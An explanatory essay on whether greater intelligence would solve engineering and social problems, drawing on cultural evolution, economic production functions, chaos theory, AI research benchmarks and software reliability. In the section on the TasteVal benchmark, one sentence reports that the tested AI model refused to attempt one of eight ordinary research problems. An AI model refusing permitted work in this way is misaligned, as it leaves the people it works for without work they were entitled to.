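# Can greater intelligence solve engineering and social problems? Evidence from complex systems development

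## The claim that more intelligence would solve our problems

Many people expect that minds far more capable than today's humans, whether artificial or biological, would solve most of the problems people now find hard, such as disease, unreliable software, railways that open years late, poverty and war. This expectation is older than modern artificial intelligence (AI), and it appeals to both engineers and social reformers. A large technical system such as an air traffic control network has thousands of parts that affect one another, and its builders often misjudge what it will cost and how it will fail. Social programmes disappoint their planners in similar ways. People naturally suppose that more intelligent builders and planners would have done better.

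Whether greater intelligence would have prevented an engineering failure depends on what the designers lacked. If a bridge fell because its designers reasoned badly from measurements they had, better reasoning would have kept it up. If nobody had yet measured how a bridge of that shape moves in the wind, the designers may have needed wind tunnel tests more than greater intelligence.

### Good, Vinge and Bostrom

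The British mathematician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, predicted a machine good enough at design to design a better one. After that, he wrote, "all the problems of science and technology will be handed over to machines". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) extended the forecast to medicine, which he expected to make giant strides every month, and to politics and economics, where he expected machines to offer useful suggestions. He thought these suggestions would be necessary because the machines would also lead to overpopulation once disease disappeared and unemployment once robots did the work. In a note at the end of the essay, an editor of the volume warned that some scientific problems might resist even a very capable artificial mind for a very long time, and that human scientists might have clues from experience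 that nobody could translate into machine language.

Later writers quote a passage from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided the machine is docile enough to tell people how to control it. Most of this reasoning concerns how much intelligence there would be. The conclusion about inventions also assumes that inventing is almost entirely intellectual work, so that a sufficiently intelligent machine would never have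 to wait for materials, measurements or permits.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that greater intelligence would solve problems faster. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests solutions in the world itself. Humans can test possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations at much higher speed would surpass humans as humans surpassed other animals. This is plausible, but if the mind's picture of the world is wrong, faster simulation will produce wrong answers sooner. Vinge also did not think speed was everything, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight.

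The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the broadest version of this claim in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the ablest humans at almost everything, including original science and social skills. He found it "hard to think of any problem" that such an intellect could not solve or at least help people solve. With advanced nanotechnology, he wrote, it could eliminate disease, poverty and environmental destruction. He also expected it to predict the results of policies better than humans can. All of this depended on its having friendly aims, since Bostrom thought a superintelligence could just as well devote itself to making paperclips. The claim about solving problems concerns only what a superintelligence could accomplish if it were trying to help.

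### Three claims in one

Passages like these conflate three claims. The weakest is that people or machines with more intelligence do better on many problems. A stronger claim is that intelligence is enough to solve a given problem, so a sufficiently capable mind could solve it with what is already available. The strongest is that intelligence reliably solves problems of every kind, whether mathematical, mechanical, medical or political.

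Hardly anyone disputes that intelligence helps solve problems. Chess is a good candidate for a problem where it is enough, because the rules are fully known and a player can check a line of play by reasoning alone. The claim that needs testing is that intelligence is enough to solve every problem, and few writers assert this without qualification. Good's sentence of 1959 comes close, but only for science and technology. Bostrom covers every field but allows that intelligence might only help.

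One of the three claims can also be false while another is true. A social problem that defeated very capable planners would count against the universal claim but not the mildest one, since those planners might still have done better than less capable ones. The way to learn where intelligence is enough is to find out which kinds of problem thinking can solve.

### Terms

Testing this claim requires a definition of intelligence that does not settle the answer in advance. One common definition comes close to settling it. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the risks of advanced AI, defines greater-than-human intelligence in a machine as the ability to achieve goals more effectively than humans can, in a wider range of environments. This includes manipulating the social environment. Under this definition, a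 more intelligent machine is one that solves more problems, so any failure shows only that the machine was less intelligent than people thought.

A narrower definition of intelligence, as the ability to reason, learn and find good plans from the information one has, leaves the question open. If two travellers have the same railway timetable, the one who finds the quicker connection has shown more intelligence. Knowledge is information and skill that someone has already acquired, including practical skill that is hard to write down, such as a baker's sense of when dough has risen enough. Feedback is information about whether an action worked, which people get by acting and observing the result. A doctor who gives a drug and takes the patient's temperature the next morning is collecting feedback, and could not have got it sooner by thinking harder the night before.

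An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and enforcement that shapes how people or agents act together. Traffic law is an institution with rules about who gives way, examiners who license drivers, and police who stop those who break the rules. A complex system's behaviour depends on many interactions among its parts, so studying the parts separately is not enough to predict it. For example, inspecting every car on a motorway would not show where the next jam will form.

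Reliability is the probability that a system works as required for a stated time under stated conditions. It falls quickly as the number of parts grows. If a machine has 100 parts that fail independently, each part has a 99 percent chance of lasting the year, and any one failure stops the machine, then the machine's chance of lasting the year is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits the result, so adding more of the others helps little. On a field short of water, for example, extra fertiliser does almost nothing. The dispute over intelligence is largely about when intelligence is the binding constraint. The writer Kevin Kelly, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, have all argued, from quite different starting points, that something else often runs short first.

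### Why humans came to dominate

The best historical argument for the optimists is that humans came to dominate other animals, many of them faster and stronger, because of their brains. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this case in MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*. He objects when people say that intelligence is no match for a gun, "as if guns had grown on trees", or ask where an AI would get money, since humans invented both. He adds that humans have reached the moon, although their bodies cannot survive in a vacuum.

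This is a serious answer to the claim that resources or institutions are the real constraint. Minds made weapons, money, laws and laboratories, and if a mind can make the input it lacks, the shortage is only temporary.

In *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (2023), Harvard University anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that the tools and know-how people depend on are "not primarily the products of individual brain power". He attributes them to cumulative cultural evolution, in which each generation learns selectively from the one before, adds some improvements, mistakes and lucky accidents, and passes on a larger stock. Over time the stock outgrows what any one person could work out in a lifetime.

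People can make something work long before they understand why it works, or without ever understanding it. They built early steam engines first and learned about thermodynamics from them. Traditional cooks in the Americas put wood ash in their maize meal, which releases niacin and so prevents pellagra, a deadly deficiency disease. When interviewers asked why, the cooks said it was their custom and not necessary.

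However, copying alone does little to help a population, because it depends on some people using their own intelligence to find out what works. Henrich and McElreath's *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* explains a simple model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers. Some people learn by trying things out, which lowers their fitness somewhat. Their fitness, *I*, is the same however many copiers there are. Others copy, and have fitness *S*. When copiers are rare, *S* is higher than *I*, because most of the people they copy have tested their behaviour for themselves. As the share of copiers, *p*, rises, more of them copy one another and fall behind when the environment changes, so *S* drops. Selection stops favouring copiers when *S* = *I*. The population's average fitness is then *pS* + (1 − *p*)*I*, which equals *I*, the same as if nobody copied.

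Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson extended the model and found that copying raises average fitness if it lets people accumulate behaviour that no individual could acquire in a lifetime, or if it makes individual learning more efficient. Henrich and McElreath think that both happen in humans and that accumulation matters far more. In either case, someone has to keep testing behaviour in the real world.

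### Burke and Wills

Henrich and McElreath use Robert O'Hara Burke's expedition across Australia in 1860 and 1861 to show what happens to people without that stock of knowledge. Burke, William John Wills, John King and Charles Gray walked from a depot at Cooper Creek, in the dry interior, almost to the north coast. Gray died on the way back. The other three reached the depot on 21 April 1861, about nine hours after the men guarding it had given up and left. They tried to reach a settlement to the south-west, but lost their last two camels and ended up living beside the creek on what they could find. Burke and Wills died within about ten weeks, although the Yandruwandha people lived well in the same country on fish and cakes of nardoo, a fern whose spore cases the explorers mistook for seeds.

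Wills kept a journal almost to the end, and it shows that he was intelligent. He noted what his hosts ate and went to stay with them to learn more. On 11 May Burke and King set out to learn all they could about nardoo, but the Yandruwandha had moved camp. Six days later King spotted the plant growing on a flat, and Wills thought the party could now support itself. The men gathered, cleaned and pounded it, but grew weaker. Wills tried eating less nardoo and chewing tobacco. On 20 June, when the three of them were eating four to five pounds a day, he wrote, "I cannot understand this nardoo at all". He had correctly worked out that it could not sustain life by itself. In his last entry he described starving on it as "by no means very unpleasant", apart from the weakness, because it satisfied his appetite completely, so he did not feel the hunger that ordinarily signals a failing diet.

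The usual explanation is that nardoo contains an enzyme that breaks down thiamine (vitamin B1), and that the Yandruwandha knew how to prepare it safely. Accounts differ on what the explorers got wrong. The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* says they ate the plant raw, while State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* blames their failure to soak it. Neither account fits Wills's journal well, since he mentions eating nardoo porridge and describes his hosts serving him raw nardoo flour mixed with water as a delicacy. In *More like a picnic party* (2017), the historian David Phoenix, who walked the whole route and went through the surviving records, rejects the idea that nardoo poisoned the men at all.

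Henrich's point still holds despite the doubt about the chemistry, because King survived. After the other two died, he found the Yandruwandha, who took him in and fed him until a rescue party arrived in September. His intelligence had not changed between June and July, but he had joined people who knew how to live there and were willing to share their food.

The case is less clear evidence about intelligence than Henrich and McElreath suggest, though. They write that the planning could not have been more extensive, but the National Museum of Australia describes a leader with no experience of exploration and a supply party that set out three months late. The explorers also buried a letter at the depot and took care to leave no trace of their visit, so when two colleagues returned on 8 May, they saw nothing disturbed and left. A visible mark on a tree might well have saved Burke and Wills,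 and thinking of one would not have required great intelligence.

Burke's party and the Yandruwandha had similar intelligence but very different knowledge, so comparing them shows how much knowledge matters when intelligence stays the same, but not what far greater intelligence could do with the explorers' knowledge. Henrich's other case, a party of 27 Americans who got lost in the forests of Panama in 1854 after ignoring local advice, has the same limitation. Both stories are also famous because they ended badly.

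So the optimists can fairly conclude that mental capacity was necessary. Other apes learn from one another, but there is little reason to think that they build up knowledge over generations as humans do, and the ability to learn is part of intelligence. Henrich's theory also gives the optimists some support. He holds that larger and better connected populations accumulate know-how faster, and Bostrom points out that artificial minds would be easy to copy, so a great many could exist at once. If they shared what they learned, they might build up their own culture much faster than people did.

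Henrich can fairly conclude that human dominance is poor evidence for what a single brilliant mind could do alone. Guns came from minds, as Yudkowsky says, but they took a great many minds, working over many generations with a great deal of trial and error. Stories about lost explorers cannot show how much of that trial and error a better mind could skip, which is the main disagreement.

### Putting the claim to the test

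Other evidence can come closer to testing the claim. Theory can show that some problems are hard for any reasoner, or that some inputs cannot replace others. Records of thousands of software and construction projects show how often plans fail and by how much, but seldom how clever the planners were. Investigations of single failures cover only one case each, but give a detailed account of who knew what and when. In laboratory experiments, researchers can change the people or the rules and keep everything else the same. Field trials of social programmes show whether a plan that looked good to well-informed people worked in practice. The newest evidence comes from AI systems, whose abilities have risen quickly while laboratories, courts and building sites have changed much less. This is about as close as we can get to a direct test of what more intelligence does.

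The same question applies to all the evidence: if the builders or planners had been much more intelligent and nothing else had changed, would the outcome have differed? These more intelligent people start with the same information, money, time, tools and rules as the real ones had. Whatever they then choose to do counts as a result of their intelligence, including running an extra test or asking the neighbours how to cook a fern.

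## Theory of intelligence as one input among several

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei uses a term from economics to consider this question one field at a time. The marginal return to labour is the extra output from one more worker when everything else is held fixed. It is close to zero when something else limits output. Amodei suggests talking about the marginal return to intelligence in the same way, and asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task and how soon.

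### Amodei's five limits

Amodei names five things that can limit what a very intelligent mind achieves. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments often have to be run in sequence because each builds on the last. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. The third is that some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead. The fourth is human constraints, including laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. The fifth is physical law, which rules out some things, such as travelling faster than light.

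Slow experiments and missing data both limit feedback, while many of the human constraints are institutional. More ideas may do little about institutional constraints. *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, in Arena Magazine, gives the examples of American healthcare and defence procurement, where creative reform plans have existed for decades without the political will to carry them out.

Amodei does not think these limits are permanent, except for physical laws. Intelligent researchers could find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, build a bigger accelerator, or help redesign clinical trials. He expects the other factors to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but he expects intelligent researchers to find ways around more and more of them over time.

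His best evidence comes from biology, where he used to work. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. He thinks that having many more talented researchers could raise that rate tenfold or more. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

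This is decent evidence that ideas were scarce, though hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. We remember CRISPR because it worked, and nobody has counted the ideas that looked just as promising in the 1980s but would have wasted years of laboratory time. Scientists who make one big discovery also tend to get more money and better students, which would help them make another even if they were no more skilled than their rivals.

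### Thinkism and its critics

Kevin Kelly takes a stronger position in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website, The Technium. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". He argues that nobody could discover how the human body works by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, because the discovery takes a great many experiments, whose contradictory results require more. Even if physicists were a thousand times smarter, he writes, "without a Collider, they will know nothing new".

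Vinge's argument about mental simulation suggests that a fast enough mind could run the experiments on a computer instead. Kelly answers that a simulation is faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and that checking whether the omission matters takes real time. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. He still accepts that researchers can use simulations to choose the most promising experiments, and that AI will speed up science significantly.

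The claim about the collider is too strong. Scientists sometimes learn something new from old results. Biologists, for example, had made the basic observation behind CRISPR long before anyone saw how it could be used. Kelly is still right that somebody then had to test the idea in a laboratory. Thinking can replace some experiments, and the disagreement is about how many.

Other critics think that Amodei concedes too much. They object that he mostly describes a large population of AIs somewhat smarter than the best humans, and gives no reason why progress should stop there. Much greater minds, they argue, could vastly expand the supply of energy and computing power. Such minds might also build robots that run laboratory experiments ten times faster than people can, or develop nanotechnology that speeds up experiments further. On this view, being sure that a limit will hold means believing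 that no mind could find a way round it, even with more intellectual work than civilisation has ever put into any subject.

Amodei expects AI to help build smarter AI, but thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine because other factors will still limit what AI can do. This assumes that smarter AI could not get around those limits, which is what his critics dispute. But the critics have not shown that it could, and robots and power stations take time to build.

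### How well intelligence replaces other inputs

Economists have a formula that makes this disagreement precise. Suppose that output *Y* depends on intelligence, *I*, and on *K*, which stands for every other input, such as laboratories, data, time and permits:

Y = (aI^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight on intelligence is *a*, which lies between 0 and 1, and ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is higher when the inputs replace each other more easily. If thinking becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the other inputs, a producer minimizing costs will increase the ratio of thinking to other inputs by about σ percent.

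If *a* = 0.5 and *K* = 1, one unit of intelligence gives one unit of output. When the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to *Y* = 2*I*/(*I* + 1). Doubling intelligence then raises output to 1.33, and a hundredfold increase raises it to 1.98. Output never reaches 2, however large *I* is. When the elasticity is 1, ρ is 0 and the formula approaches *Y* = *I*^0.5 × *K*^0.5. Output then has no upper limit, and a hundredfold increase in intelligence raises it tenfold.

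| Elasticity | ρ | Output with 10 times the intelligence | Output with 100 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.45 | 3.92 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.77 | 5.99 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.33 | 30.3 | none |

The rows differ much less at ten times the intelligence than at a hundred times, so it would be hard to tell from the effects of a modest improvement whether there was a ceiling.

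Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output, but the ceiling's height also depends on *a*, the weight on intelligence. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is twice today's output if *a* is 0.5 and ten times today's output if *a* is 0.9. The software engineer Fred Brooks applied similar arithmetic to programming effort.

Kelly's collider corresponds to an elasticity of zero, where output equals whichever input is smaller and extra intelligence adds nothing. Amodei's view is closer to an elasticity that starts low and rises. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a hypothesis by the economist Charles Jones that would explain such a rise. He suggests that in the short run people cannot make good use of extra labour without more equipment, but over time they invent methods that suit whatever they have plenty of.

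Amodei's critics are in effect disputing the assumption that *K* stays fixed. The ceiling is proportional to *K*, so it would rise tenfold if intelligent machines built ten times as many laboratories and everything else that goes with them. The formula with *K* = 1 shows only what intelligence can do before it has built anything.

It may also overstate the gains that come afterwards. Doubling both *I* and *K* doubles *Y*, which makes sense for a bakery, since a second identical bakery would make just as much bread. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research is different. Two identical teams might make the same discovery, and the second copy would be nearly worthless.

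### Estimates for AI research

The best-studied case is AI research, where the main inputs are the work of researchers and the computing power they use for experiments. If AI systems took over the researchers' work, progress might speed up enormously without any more chips, or it might soon stall for lack of experiments. The outcome depends largely on the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs, which measures how easily more research work can make up for limited computing power.

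One way to guess the elasticity of substitution between inputs to AI research is to borrow an estimate from another industry. Forethought discusses an estimate of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research had the same elasticity, with equal weights on its two inputs, unlimited intelligence would make AI software improve only about six times faster than it does now.

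Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one firm in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and they measured how much the firms responded by using more computing per employee. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that thinking can easily replace computing.

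They then tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a firm can run at nearly the size of its largest models, and got an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more large experiments.

The two results conflict because a unit of computing got cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that one experiment at their scale got more expensive, even relative to wages. The estimate therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and the data are not enough to determine that.

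Neither estimate is solid. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing, the first fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough to imply a ceiling. They also had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every firm in every year. As they acknowledge, this essentially assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, which could make the second estimate badly wrong.

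The ratio itself is doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10 percent. That estimate and the ratio may define research differently, but they differ too much for an argument to rely heavily on either.

Forethought thinks the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. It points out that over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, but algorithms kept improving. This is a good reason to doubt an elasticity near zero. Its other main argument is that a ceiling below ten times today's speed is implausible, because unlimited researchers could design better experiments, run smaller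 ones and stop failing ones early. This argument rests on judgement and conversations with AI researchers, not measurement.

Forethought adds that the exact elasticity within its range makes little difference at first. It matters more as intelligence increases. With a thousand times the intelligence, the formula gives about 10 times the output at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 times at an elasticity of 1.

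By contrast, Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most computing to find and validate. If so, small experiments would miss many of the best ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They would like AI companies to randomly assign different amounts of staff and computing to research teams and compare their progress. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Whitfill and Anson Ho argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data are less reliable than most people realise. Whitfill also grants that the elasticity may change over time. If it fell below 1, progress could accelerate for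 a while and then fizzle out.

### Predicting chaotic systems

For one of Amodei's limits, mathematics gives a clearer answer. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so two nearly identical starting points soon lead to very different results. Suppose that an error begins at size *e*, doubles every *d* days, and makes the forecast useless when it reaches size *E*. The forecast then lasts for

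T = d × log₂(E/e)

days. If errors double every two days and the forecast fails when the error is 64 times its starting size, it lasts for six doublings, or 12 days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would allow about ten more doublings. That would extend the forecast by 20 days, to 32, and another thousandfold improvement would add only another 20.

The formula has no term for intelligence. A forecaster who reasons badly or uses the wrong equations will get fewer than 12 days, and a more intelligent one could close that gap. She might also combine the existing measurements better and so start with a smaller error. But with the same starting error, even a perfect reasoner with a perfect model could not forecast past day 12. Amodei makes the same point about the three-body problem, the problem of predicting how three objects move under one another's gravity. He expects even an extremely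 powerful AI to predict such systems only slightly further ahead than today's people and computers can.

The weather may be even harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones, such as storms. As instruments capture finer detail, the remaining errors double more quickly, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the last. If the first halving of the error adds two days, the second adds one day, the third adds half a day, and so on, then even endless improvement adds only four days. Meteorologists have traditionally put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks. Recent experiments with machine-learning weather models have reopened the question of whether forecasts could go further, but a model in which small errors grow too slowly would also make the weather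 look more predictable than it is.

People can sometimes build things that work under conditions they cannot predict exactly. An engineer cannot say how hard the wind will blow on a given day next year, but she can design a bridge to withstand the strongest gust it is likely to face. To estimate that gust, she relies on measurements of past winds that other people collected.

### Judgement that saves experiments

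If intelligence can partly replace feedback, a better judge of experiments should need fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test described each experiment in words but wrote no code for it. A second AI system, the same one in every run, carried out the experiment on a single H100, a common AI processor, and reported the result. The model then chose what to try next. Each run ended after 40 hours of processor time or five days, whichever came first.

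Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem. The experts worked with the same assistant and the same limits but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem. If that attempt needed 40 hours of processor time to reach a certain score and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient.

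Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best human (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would need about 17 hours to match what the best human did in 40. The average covers seven problems because the model refused to attempt one. The comparison does not obviously favor the model, since Jaffe and Sherburn averaged its results over six attempts per problem but kept only the best human attempt. The model's runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'.

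Part of this skill is predicting how experiments will turn out, since researchers can skip those whose results they can already predict. In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. They compared the models with a naive guess that each score would equal the previous one. Some of that guess's error is unavoidable because scores vary randomly, and the best model eliminated about half of the avoidable error.

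More thinking may help too. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, it began writing down predictions in advance and setting conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no improvement.

This is direct evidence against the strict version of thinkism, since better judgement substituted for extra equipment. In the production function, better judgement acts like an increase in *K*. Multiplying *K* by 2.3 would raise the ceiling in the first example from 2 to 4.6. But the model still had to run experiments, and it is less clear whether it can reach results that people could not. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6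 months, with no sign of speeding up.

The eight problems also leave out much of what makes research slow. Scoring a solution typically took less than ten minutes, so nobody had to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. Each problem came with a reliable measure of success, which researchers at the frontier often have to invent. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid that measure on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the human baseline to 0.54. The drop could be chance, since it comes from only four problems, and the humans in the baseline had been able to see their scores. A single processor is also tiny by the standards of a leading AI company, and no problem required researchers to coordinate with each other.

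Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model solutions and found no component new to the literature in any of them. The human solutions had none either, so the test cannot show whether models or humans are better at inventing methods.

No one had to choose which problem to work on, either. A separate Anthropic benchmark, TASTE, comes closer to testing that choice. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and models have to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other human researchers would agree with those preferences about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether the experts were right.

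## Theory and experiments on making software reliable

Intelligence should matter more in software than in any other kind of engineering, because a program contains no steel or concrete and programmers can change it by typing. But large programs are often late and full of faults. In the mid-1980s, two prominent software engineers argued that neither better tools nor AI would help much. They gave different reasons, and only some of those reasons would still hold if programmers were much more intelligent.

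### Brooks's arithmetic

In *No Silver Bullet*, Fred Brooks (1986) separated essential difficulty from accidental difficulty. Essential difficulty, also called essential complexity, belongs to the problem itself and would remain even with perfect tools. For example, a payroll program has to apply every tax rule. Accidental difficulty comes from the way people happen to make software at the time, such as waiting hours for a shared computer to run a program. Brooks thought most of the big past gains had come from removing accidental difficulty. By most estimates, high-level languages had made programmers at least five times as productive by letting them write formulas instead of instructions for moving numbers around inside the machine.

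The limit on such gains is simple arithmetic. If a share *a* of the effort is accidental and a new tool removes all of it, the remaining effort is 1 − *a*, so the work goes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − a)

If half the effort is accidental, the best possible tool doubles productivity. If three quarters is accidental, the gain is fourfold, and a tenfold gain needs *a* = 0.9. Brooks doubted that accidental effort still made up nine tenths of the work. He therefore predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade, though he expected many smaller improvements to add up to a tenfold gain eventually. He had no measurement of *a* and relied on his own judgement that most of the time now went on the concepts.

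Brooks gave four reasons why the essential part is hard. Programs are complex, because no two parts are alike and the parts interact. They have to conform to other people's systems and rules, many of them arbitrary. They keep changing, because users find new uses for them and because laws and machines change. They are invisible, so programmers have nothing like a floor plan that shows a whole design at a glance.

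Fred Brooks expected little from AI. "The hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it", he wrote, so a machine that recognised speech would hardly help. He had more hope for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, because they could pass on the habits of the best programmers to beginners.

### Whether intelligence can reduce essential difficulty

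Brooks's formula assumes that the essential work takes as long as before. If that work also becomes *k* times faster, the gain is *k*/(1 − *a*). With *a* = 0.5, removing all the accidental work only doubles productivity, but also making the essential work five times faster raises it tenfold. The limit therefore applies to tools that help programmers express a design, but would not apply to a mind that designs faster.

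Brooks thought that ability mattered to the essential work, since he recommended finding and training great designers. Some of his four difficulties also look like limits of human minds. He blamed complexity for poor communication within teams, which leads to flaws and delays, but a mind that could hold the whole design would need a smaller team. The invisibility of software matters to people because they reason well about pictures, but another kind of mind might not need pictures.

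Conformity requires knowing details such as a bank's file format, which nobody can deduce from first principles but a fast reader could learn quickly from the bank's documents. Adapting software to change can require information that isn't available yet, such as next year's tax law.

Brooks thought the hardest part of making software is deciding exactly what to build. He thought clients could not specify a modern program completely and correctly, even with engineers' help, until they had tried some versions of it. He recommended building rough prototypes and letting the client react to them.

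Suppose a project takes ten rounds of this, each with four weeks of building and one week in which the client's staff use the result, for a total of 50 weeks. A developer who builds instantly cuts this to ten weeks, all spent waiting for the staff. She can shorten it further only by needing fewer rounds. If she understands the client's business well enough to need only five, the project takes five weeks. So intelligence can reduce this essential difficulty too, by replacing some of the feedback with good guesses, much as better judgement reduced the number of experiments needed in AI research. Brooks's essay contains no evidence on how many rounds a very intelligent developer would still need.

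### Parnas and missile defence

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), needed software to detect an attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons at them. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft, sat on the panel advising the programme on its computing. He resigned in June 1985, though he had no objection to weapons research in general. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) collects the eight short essays he sent with his resignation, which explain why he thought nobody could ever trust the software.

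Parnas wrote that even the most competent programmers in the world cannot avoid faults, because programs lack the continuity of older machines. A slightly heavier load bends a beam slightly more, so an engineer who has tested a few loads can predict the effect of those in between. But a tiny change in a program's input can send it down a completely different path, and there are far too many paths to test them all.

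Programmers still produce useful software because they work by trial and error. They run a program, find and fix its faults, and try again, and they spend at least as long on this as on writing the program. Military programmers kept debugging in the field. Parnas mentions helicopters taking them to Navy ships, and debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks used in Vietnam.

SDI's programmers could not have relied on trial and error. They could not know which sensors and computers would survive the first minutes of an attack, or how the enemy's warheads and decoys would behave, since the enemy could change them on the day. Nobody could stage a realistic test, and the real battle would end before anyone could repair a fault. Parnas knew of no large software system that had gone into use without extensive testing under realistic conditions. He said he could not do the job even with all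 the resources he wanted, and he did not expect 20 years of research to change that.

Parnas concluded that AI could not help. He distrusted expert systems because their makers added a new rule whenever the old ones missed a case, until nobody could predict what the program would do. Such a system also needs experts to copy, and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Automatic programming, in which a computer writes the program from a specification, would not help either, because nobody had the information to write a trustworthy specification for SDI.

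Parnas's criticism of expert systems is outdated, because modern AI systems learn mostly from examples and don't need an expert to list the rules. They would still have no examples of an enemy's newest decoy in advance. A much more intelligent designer might do better than Parnas allowed for, by working out what kinds of decoy are physically possible and designing for all of them. But the enemy's designers might be just as intelligent, and without a realistic test nobody could tell whether the design had left something out.

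Supporters of the programme replied that testing methods could improve along with everything else. The United States never built the system that Reagan described, so events have not shown who was right. Parnas expected the software to contain subtle but fatal errors, and he added that without realistic tests nobody could be confident that it worked.

### How much testing it takes

Statistics can show how much testing would justify such trust. Suppose that a program in normal use fails at a constant average rate of λ (lambda) per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λt). Testers who want to rule out a rate of λ or worse have to run the program until a clean record would be unlikely if the rate really were that high. If "unlikely" means a chance of 5 percent, they need

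e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = (ln 20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

hours without a single failure. They can share those hours among several copies of the program.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

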